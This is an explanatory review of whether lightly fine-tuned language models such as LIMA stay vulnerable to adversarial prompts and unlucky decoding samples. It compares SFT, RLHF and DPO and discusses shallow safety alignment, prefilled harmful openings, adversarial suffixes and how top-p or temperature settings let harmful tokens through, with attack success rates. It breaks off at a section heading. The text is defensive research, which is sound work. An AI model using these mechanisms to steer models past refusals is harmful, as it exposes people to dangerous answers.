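# Do lightly tuned language models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts and unlucky decoding samples?

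## LIMA and the weakness its authors reported

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers turn such programs into chat assistants in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions.

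In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers to example prompts. Many developers then add preference training, in which people or other models judge which of several answers is better and the model learns to give answers more like the better ones. The two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the judged pairs. A chat model trained only with SFT is an SFT-only model, and one that also had preference training is a preference-trained model.

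Preference data is expensive to collect, and in early 2023 nobody knew how much an assistant's quality depended on it. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), presented at NeurIPS 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples without any preference training. Alignment here means the whole process of making a base model behave as users want. People sometimes preferred the resulting chat model's answers to those of commercial assistants.

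"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports in its closing discussion that the model "is not as robust as product-grade models". LIMA typically answers well, but "an unlucky sample during decoding or an adversarial prompt" can often produce a weak response. If this holds for lightly tuned models in general (those tuned on hundreds to tens of thousands of examples, usually by SFT alone), a good average score is a poor guide to such a model's worst behaviour.

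### Two ways to get a weak response

Decoding is the rule that picks output tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Most chat systems sample from the probabilities instead. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, with a penalty on repeating earlier tokens. Under those settings, LIMA can give a good answer on one draw and a bad one, called an "unlucky sample", on the next.

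An adversarial prompt is an input that someone wrote, or found by search, to make a model fail. People call it a jailbreak when the aim is to get the model to answer a harmful request.

"Weak" can also mean either that an answer fails the request, because it is wrong, off the point or badly formed, or that it is unsafe. Zhou and colleagues did not separate these meanings when they reported the weakness, and the tests for them differ. For safety, researchers usually send a model a list of harmful requests and have a judge, normally another model or a classifier, label each answer as harmful, refused or acceptable. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues did not calculate an ASR for LIMA under attack.

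### The recipe

The base model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The 1,000 examples come to roughly 750,000 tokens. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 of them, wikiHow 200 and a Reddit forum for short fiction 150. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts and uniform answers. For instance, they kept only well-rated Stack Exchange answers that were of moderate length and not written in the first person, to match the style of an assistant.

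Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts (1.3%) had some degree of toxicity or malice. To teach the model to decline such requests, the authors wrote replies that refuse in part or in full and explain why.

Training ran for 15 passes over the examples. A worsening ability to predict held-out text is usually a sign of overtraining, but here the answers improved while the predictions got worse. The team therefore chose by hand among versions from the fifth to the tenth pass, based on their answers to 50 development prompts.

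Zhou and colleagues based the recipe on what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which of the formats it can already produce to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. But a base model has also learned how people write insults, scams and confident nonsense. If tuning mostly selects a style of reply, the hypothesis gives no reason to think that tuning removes these other kinds of text, and a prompt or decoding sample that strays from the selected style could bring them back. Zhou and colleagues did not argue this, but it fits the weakness they reported.

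### What the tests found

The main test used 300 prompts, 230 written by the team and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, the researchers generated one answer from LIMA and one from each of five other models. Crowd workers saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better.

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other model better |
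|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The Alpaca row is the cleanest comparison. The team trained that model by fine-tuning the same 65B LLaMA on 52,000 examples published by another group, so it differs from LIMA mainly in its tuning data. LIMA, with the smaller and more carefully chosen set, won about twice as often as it lost. LIMA also beat DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, but DaVinci003 had a different base model, so votes between the two cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of pretraining.

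Because some of the competing models were polished products, the authors also graded 50 LIMA answers on an absolute scale. Of these, 25 were excellent, 19 merely met the requirements, and 6 failed. The authors saw no pattern in the failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 4 answers failed. That is a higher rate, 20% compared with 12%, but there are far too few cases to call it a difference.

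When tested for safety on 30 potentially sensitive prompts, LIMA answered 24 (80%) safely. These included 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. Whether it refused seemed to depend on how openly the user stated the harmful purpose. LIMA declined to give out a celebrity's address, but it recommended a drug to a user who described wanting to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet.

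These counts are small, so their confidence intervals are wide. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p that is statistically compatible with an observed share p̂ in n trials, meaning that |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 24 safe answers out of 30, it runs from about 63% to 90%. For the 6 safe answers to 10 malicious requests, it runs from about 31% to 83%. LIMA's true rate of safe answers to malicious requests could therefore have been a third or more than four-fifths, and this test is too small to distinguish those rates. For the 6 failures among 50 graded answers, the interval is about 6% to 24%. The calculation also treats the prompts as a random draw from the requests that users make, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

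The last test was ten live conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had only one exchange, and the model failed 15 of 42 turns. In six of the ten conversations, it lost track within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the data, tuned a new copy from the base model, and held ten more conversations from the same starting prompts. The new model failed 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Turns within a conversation are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to forty-odd, but a drop in failures from 36% to 2% is hard to attribute to chance.

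That result supports the idea that the ability was already there and needed little training to bring it out. It also shows how much a lightly tuned model's reliability depends on whether its few examples happen to cover the situation. Thirty dialogues were enough to repair LIMA's dialogue, but the authors did not test whether thirty or three hundred well-chosen refusals would have repaired its handling of malicious requests.

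### The missing measurements

LIMA gives no figure for the "often" in its admission. The vote and the safety check each used only one sampled answer per prompt, so they cannot show how much another answer to the same prompt would differ.

LIMA's 6 unsafe answers to 30 prompts fit two explanations. Perhaps every prompt had a 20% chance of an unsafe answer, or perhaps 6 prompts always got one and the other 24 never did. In the first case, a user who keeps repeating any of the 30 prompts will eventually get an unsafe answer, while in the second, luck plays no part. Telling the two apart requires several samples per prompt, and Zhou and colleagues report no such measurement for LIMA.

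LIMA came close to testing the unlucky-sample claim, at least for helpfulness. In a side experiment on whether the quality, variety or quantity of training data mattered most, it sampled five answers to every prompt from smaller, 7-billion-parameter models and had ChatGPT grade each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 6. But it reported only the averages, with confidence intervals, and not how much the grades varied among the five answers to a given prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes a case of such variation, in which one fine-tuned model gave two different answers to the same prompt, and urges everyone to repeat safety evaluations.

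There is even less evidence for the adversarial half of the claim. The sensitive prompts were requests a user might type, and nobody in the study systematically tried to break the model. GPT-4, Claude and the rest had answered the same 30 prompts for the vote, but the team did not report how safe those answers were, so the study offers no comparison to support "not as robust as product-grade models". The admission is best read as an honest report of what the authors noticed while using their model. The weakness is probably real, but they did not report how often it occurs.

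### Early criticism, and what can be said for the authors

An early critique on an online forum for alignment researchers called the paper misleading, partly because its abstract combines ties with wins when it says that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Without the ties, LIMA won 18 of every 75 comparisons, or 24%. The criticism of the abstract is fair, though the paper does report the full split.

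A more important objection was that a vote on average preference is poor at detecting rare failures, and developers use preference training partly to make bad answers rare. Suppose one assistant writes slightly better answers than another but abuses the user one time in ten. It could still win a pairwise vote comfortably, though few people would want to deploy it. Nothing in the LIMA study shows that the model behaved like this, but the main test's results would have been much the same if it had.

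The critique also faulted the safety check because the team had written most of the test prompts themselves. That objection fits this case badly. It applies when a team fails to break its own system, which shows little about whether others can, but these prompts drew unsafe answers 6 times in 30 with no special effort. If anything, the result should worry a reader more because it came from the model's own makers.

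LIMA's central claim was about getting quality from little data, and the comparison with Alpaca supports it. Its authors disclosed their decoding settings, sample sizes and failures, and volunteered the robustness problem. The tools for testing robustness were also immature. Automated search for adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a request to stop a model refusing, reached chat models like these in July 2023, two months after LIMA. But the authors overreached when they treated the vote as strong support for the hypothesis.

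### Style, substance and the hypothesis

The critique asked why the paper included no standard benchmarks. In the discussion below it, someone replied that tests of general knowledge mostly measure pretraining and are a poor gauge of alignment. Later work partly supports both sides.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the LIMA-tuned copy got 14.7% right and the maths-tuned copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA paper's instructions to annotators, it preferred the LIMA-tuned copy 84.4% of the time. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on a second task, which used multi-step reasoning questions, so its preferences were an inconsistent guide to accuracy. A possible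 explanation from their error analysis is that formatting mistakes largely disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

The weak responses that LIMA admits to, meaning answers that fail the request, may have been more common than the vote implied, because voters can prefer an answer that has the right style even when its content is wrong.

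Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the dispute on loose wording and offer a definition. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with weights θ, the complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average on T when it can use the weights. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model makes this length small for many tasks that are hard to program from scratch. A program can consist of a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small change to the weights, so its length can be used to compare very different kinds of light tuning.

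Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound, and some of the bounds are tiny. The pretrained models in the study started between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. The definition is also compatible with the earlier criticism, because it includes δ, so the hypothesis can hold at 70% accuracy even if much more data matters at 90%.

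The sharpened hypothesis settles less about robustness because its score is an average over inputs. A program that reaches 90% meets the target however badly it does on the remaining tenth, even if an adversary can find those inputs at will. So the hypothesis can be entirely right even if the model has the weakness that LIMA reports.

### LIMA's data in a second model

As groundwork for their study of adversarial suffixes, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested how safe LIMA's data makes a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Lima-7B, on the LIMA examples and sent it harmful requests with no suffix attached. They remark in a footnote that fine-tuning on this data "did little to improve model safety". An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the figures. In the table below, Saferpaca-7B is another SFT-only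 model, and Llama2-7B-Chat is a preference-trained model from Meta.

| Set of requests | Number | Lima-7B | Saferpaca-7B | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 25 | 76% | 4% | 0% |
| I-CoNa (hate speech) | 178 | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| I-Controversial | 40 | 65% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 65% | 3% | 0% |
| Q-Harm | 100 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of the five | | 63.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

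The percentages are shares of harmful answers. Q-Harm's figure may be lower partly because it contains some innocent questions. Meade and colleagues used greedy decoding, so unlucky sampling did not affect these numbers. They classified the answers with Llama-Guard, a model built to flag harmful content. When they labelled 256 answers from their suffix experiments themselves, their agreement with Llama-Guard reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, Llama-Guard flags offensive text whether or not it helps with the request, and it received only the first 64 tokens of each answer.

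Lima-7B is about a ninth the size of LIMA, and Zhou and colleagues had found that models this small trained more stably on at least 2,000 examples. It was also trained for three passes over the data, while the original team chose among versions trained for five to ten. Either difference might have left the 13 refusals with less influence than they had in the 65B model. The table has no row for the base model before tuning, so it shows how much harm remained but not how much the tuning changed it. Still, the two studies do not conflict, because LIMA's unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%, a range that includes 63%.

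Saferpaca-7B is the more instructive comparison because it also had no preference training. Its data came from Bianchi and colleagues, who had built it for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) by adding up to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Meade and colleagues used the version with all 2,000, which made up about 9% of the data, compared with 1.3% for LIMA. Enough supervised examples can evidently teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests without preference training. The lack of preference training therefore does not by itself explain Lima-7B's score, and the scarcity of refusals in its data is the more likely cause. However, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* covers direct questions but not adversarial attacks, which are harder to refuse, and Bianchi and colleagues wrote that they expected expert attackers to find ways to jailbreak their models.

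## How supervised and preference training shape a model's answers

If 2,000 safety examples are enough to make an SFT-only model refuse plainly harmful requests, it isn't obvious what preference training would add. SFT uses only answers that somebody chose as good, while preference training also uses bad ones, so the two methods could produce models that differ in how likely they are to give bad answers.

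### What supervised fine-tuning scores

Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it. SFT adjusts the model to minimise a loss, which for one example is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each next token of the example answer. The loss is computed only on that answer, not on text the model would have written itself.

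Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of the example answer must lower that of others, but the loss doesn't depend on which ones. Suppose a model gives the example answer a probability of 90%. The loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, whether the other 10% goes to a clumsy paraphrase or a string of abuse. Bad answers become rare only if the model generalizes from the good ones, and LIMA's training examples included only 13 refusals.

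During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model always continues text from a good answer. In use it continues its own text, so after one badly chosen token it may be continuing text unlike any in its training examples.

Two studies measured what this training changes. Both took a tuned model's answer, gave the base model the same text up to each point, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had picked. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which covers both SFT and RLHF, reports that the two models' top-ranked tokens match at most positions. The changes are mainly to stylistic elements such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and matter more early in the answer.

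*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) examined SFT alone, with datasets ranging from LIMA's 1,000 examples to 326,000. LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters than the model has, changed the model's answers only slightly, mostly in the first 5% of each sentence, and more data barely increased the change. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of the weights, changed the answers more, across whole sentences, and made them less factual. When these fully tuned models made errors, they had often copied the wrong words from a similar example in the tuning data.

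So SFT can itself produce answers that fail to fulfill the request. The study provides no evidence about unsafe answers, because Ghosh and colleagues left the safety prompts out of their test set.

### The preference objective

In RLHF, people compare pairs of the SFT model's answers to a prompt x, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(x,y) that fits their choices. The scores are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under this model, people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

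Reinforcement learning then changes the model to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over answers that the model writes itself. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model that training started from. The constant β sets the price of moving away from it. With β at zero, the best solution would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if it scored highly only because the reward model had misjudged it.

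Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known exact solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. Preference training therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

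### What happens to a weak answer

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer to some prompt 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, and β is 0.5. Only the difference in reward between the two answers matters.

| Reward of the weak answer | Multiplier relative to the good answer | Resulting probability of the weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lower | e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 | 0.2% |
| Equal | 1 | 10% |
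| 1 higher, by mistake | e² ≈ 7.4 | 45% |

In the first row, the weak answer keeps a weight of 0.1 × 0.018 against 0.9 for the good one, so its probability is about 0.2%. That is a fiftyfold cut, which SFT has no term to produce directly, but it still leaves about one weak answer in 500. The multiplier is never zero, so no finite reward can remove an answer that the reference model allows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this as a corollary and presents it as a benefit because it keeps the model from collapsing onto one answer, though it is a drawback for safety. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes existing harmful capabilities less likely to appear, and that a suitable trigger can bring them back.

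The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it also shows how a prompt could be such a trigger. If the reward gap stays at 2 but an unusual prompt makes the reference model give the weak answer 99% of the time, the same multiplier leaves that answer with a probability of about 64%. The reward scores are still correct and training cuts the odds of the weak answer by the same factor as before, but those odds started much higher.

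The last row of the table shows a different danger. If the reward model wrongly scores the weak answer 1 higher, perhaps because the people comparing answers liked its confident tone, training makes that answer more than four times as common. SFT can copy a bad example, but its loss doesn't promote bad answers that are missing from the examples. A smaller β makes the problem worse. At β = 0.05, a value researchers have used in practice, a mistake of only 0.1 would have the same effect as a mistake of 1 does here. All these figures describe the exact solution, which real training only approximates.

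### The same target without a reward model

DPO rests on running the formula backwards. If a model is the best solution for some reward, that reward must be β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and with it the one quantity that is too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues could then write the loss directly in terms of the model:

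L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. The step is larger when the model, compared with its reference, currently favours the wrong one.

Unlike SFT, DPO explicitly trains the model against bad answers. Ideally, the rejected answers are samples from the SFT model itself, so that training targets mistakes the model actually makes. Many developers instead reuse public preference data, whose rejected answers may be ones their model would never have given.

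*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a loss of this kind constrains only how probable the two answers are relative to each other, not the probability of either. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a twentieth, the loss improves even though both answers have become rarer. The probability they lost has gone to answers that nobody compared, some of which could also be weak. The match between DPO and the formula is exact in theory, but with limited data it guarantees little about answers outside the pairs.

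### New inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested whether this extra push helps in unfamiliar situations. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, they compared SFT with RLHF on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. For summarisation, they trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For general instructions, they tested existing models on familiar kinds of request, a broader public set, and a harder set of multi-step requests. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

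RLHF did better than SFT on every test, whether the inputs were familiar or new. It is less clear whether RLHF generalised better, meaning that its performance dropped less when the inputs changed. Both methods dropped by about the same amount when moved from Reddit to news, and again on the broader instruction set, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 percentage points on that set. RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step instructions. The paper suggests that RLHF's advantage may grow as the inputs become less familiar.

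Some of the benefit came from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning. When the team sampled 16 answers from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, the result beat plain SFT on both tasks and RLHF on summarisation. A good reward model can evidently compensate for a language model's occasional poor samples by selecting better ones.

None of the new inputs was designed to make the model fail. A news article is just unfamiliar to a model that has learnt to summarise Reddit posts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times the data halves the bound. The proof assumes a simple linear reward and training data that cover the relevant features, whereas an attacker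 looks for prompts that the data did not cover.

### A narrower range of answers

A model can produce an unlucky sample only if its answers to the same prompt vary. Kirk and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. On summarisation, the RLHF model's answers were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, showed no real difference. The same tests on general instructions gave no clear result, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

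The formula partly explains this loss of variety. When β is small, slight differences in reward become large differences in probability. When several answers earn the same reward, training keeps them in the proportions they had under the reference model, so an answer that dominated before still dominates. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings therefore define a target distribution with most of its probability around one kind of answer. But the formula also implies that a higher β should keep a model closer to the more varied SFT model. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, variety instead fell further, and they could not explain why.

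Later work makes it doubtful that preference training is the main cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every training stage. Two lines of the 7-billion-parameter model went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, but with different data. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the variation in meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's figure, averaged over 15 tasks.

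| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety in SFT, probably because only two other models had written its 2.3 million examples. The Instruct line drew on more sources and lost less variety in SFT, which left more for DPO to remove. The training data seems to matter at least as much as the method. The reinforcement learning here rewarded answers that a program could check, not ones that people liked, so the last column of changes provides little evidence about RLHF.

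The lost variety included many wrong answers. On grade-school maths problems, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model in 93%. Yet with 16 attempts per problem, every model solved 94–97% of the problems at least once. The base model could already solve most of them, and training mostly reduced the chance that a single attempt would fail the request. In the Think line, most of the loss of variety happened during SFT. But that stage used over two thousand times as many examples as LIMA's, so the result doesn't carry over to light tuning.

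The benefit also differs by task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, about 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. A narrow range of answers does not in itself protect users, because if a model's most likely answer to a prompt is harmful, less variety means users get that answer more often.

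### Safety training a few tokens deep

Safety depends on where in an answer training has its effect, as well as on the probability of the answer as a whole. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes mostly the first few tokens, and called this shallow safety alignment.

Their first test used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the base model's answers harmful, but only 2.1% when the team started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so a developer can make a model look safe merely by making refusal openings likely.

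The second test checked whether chat models rely on this. At each position in a set of prewritten harmful answers, Qi and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the base model's. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

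In a third test, Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue answers that already contained the first tokens of a harmful response. Its continuation was harmful in 42.1% of cases when it was given five such tokens and in 57.0% when it was given forty, although it almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the opening itself.

By the product rule, an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so a model can be safe on average but still easy to push into a harmful answer. Let h₁ be the first token of a harmful answer h. If π(h₁|x) is close to zero, h is improbable, even if the model would almost certainly complete it after h₁. Anything that gets the model past the first tokens removes this protection. Both an adversarial prompt and an unlucky sample can do this, so the two weaknesses LIMA reports may have a common cause.

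Qi and colleagues argue that both kinds of training allow this shortcut. People who write examples for SFT don't write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers the model writes itself. A model that has learnt to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

### Teaching a model to turn back

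To give Llama-2-7B-Chat the practice it was missing, they wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They fine-tuned the model to give the refusal even after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request. To protect the model's ordinary behaviour, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own original answers.

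| Test | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The attack success rate fell steeply where the test matched the training, and even more steeply on MaliciousInstruct with varied decoding settings. But half the attack success with suffixes on HEx-PHI remained, so shallow openings can't fully explain the vulnerability. Some of the improvement may also come from more refusal training. Still, a few hundred supervised examples of the right kind, trained with only the ordinary supervised fine-tuning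 (SFT) loss, gave a preference-trained model protection that its preference training had not.

### Why the effect stops early

Several replies tried to explain why training changes the start of an answer more than the rest. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute this to training signals that weaken along the answer, whatever the training method. On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at the start and 0.5 later, so training still has some effect later in the answer. To check their explanation, they penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, at every step. This cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% when the first four tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Their general argument is weaker than the experiment, because it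 treats SFT, RLHF and DPO as though all three minimised the SFT loss.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a proof that fits RLHF better. Let hₜ be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. Young shows that the training signal at position t depends on how strongly the choice of that token is linked to hₜ. If the first k tokens settle whether the answer is harmful, later choices can't change hₜ, and the signal after position k is exactly zero. Staying close to the base model after position k is therefore optimal under the objective.

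The proof's scope depends on that condition. A model that starts a bad answer can still stop partway, and a reward model could score stopping higher than continuing. Suppose stopping scores 2 higher, and the reference model stops 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, the exact solution would then stop about 86% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued in roughly half the cases, which suggests that training did not get close to the exact solution for openings the model rarely writes. Qi and colleagues' explanation, a lack of practice, also applies here.

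Young's remedy rewards the model for turning back at every position, even after openings it would not have written. In the exact solution, a reward of size b adds b to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model turned back 1% of the time, a reward of 5 would raise that to about 60%. This gives a theoretical reason that Qi and colleagues' recovery examples worked.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, extend the explanation to SFT and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so those later tokens provide little training signal. Their theorem bounds the signal at late positions by C√(2ε), where C is a constant and the model predicts each late token with a probability above 1 − ε. The bound is useful only when ε is tiny. In their measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening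 but stayed well below 1. They discuss values around 0.5, at which the bound no longer separates late tokens from early ones. They reasonably present the data as support for a weaker version of the idea.

The preference data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that it is often the early tokens that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

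Preference training is not necessarily shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, so even ordinary DPO had some effect beyond the first few tokens. DPO trains on entire rejected answers, whether or not the model would write them, which may give it some effect on later tokens that RLHF lacks.

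Other papers address shallow safety training differently. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer goes on, although this signal is easy to read only at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model can apparently keep writing harmful text even when its internal activity distinguishes that text as harmful. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It makes the model assess the conversation before answering, so that the decision no longer depends on the first words of a refusal.

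### SFT-only models, preference-trained models or both

The direct safety measurements come from finished chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat had both SFT and preference training, so its results show that preference training does not prevent shallowness, but they do not show which stage produced it.

The evidence for SFT-only models is less direct. The arguments about missing examples and weak late signals apply to them too, and Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models had changed mostly at the openings of sentences. But their fully fine-tuned models had changed throughout, so SFT isn't always shallow in this sense, and neither result concerned harmful requests. SFT-only and preference-trained models are probably both prone to the problem, to a degree that depends on the tuning technique and the choice of examples.

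Preference training could still make a harmful opening less likely, as the worked example suggests. How much that helps depends on how the decoding rule treats low-probability tokens.

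## How chance in decoding changes a single answer

### One decoding step

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The decoding software converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Only the gaps between logits matter, and a low temperature widens them.

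Suppose that only two first tokens are plausible after a harmful request. One begins a refusal, the other begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is 3 higher. At temperature 1, the model samples the compliance token with a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%.

| Decoding rule | Probability of the complying token |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4.7% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.4% |
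| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.9 | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 5 | 4.7% |

Top-p sampling with a 90% threshold removes the complying token because the refusing token alone has a probability of 95.3%. Top-k sampling instead draws from the k most likely tokens. With k = 5, the complying token stays in the draw, and it would stay even with a probability of one in a million if fewer than five tokens ranked above it.

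Top-p's protection ends abruptly when the gap falls below ln 9, about 2.2. If a different wording narrows the gap from 3 to 2, the refusing token's probability drops to 88.1%. That is short of 90%, so top-p includes the complying token again, and its probability jumps from zero to 11.9%. An adversarial prompt therefore only has to push the gap below 2.2 for an unlucky draw to be able to produce a harmful answer, even if refusal is still the most likely opening.

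### Small risks over a long answer

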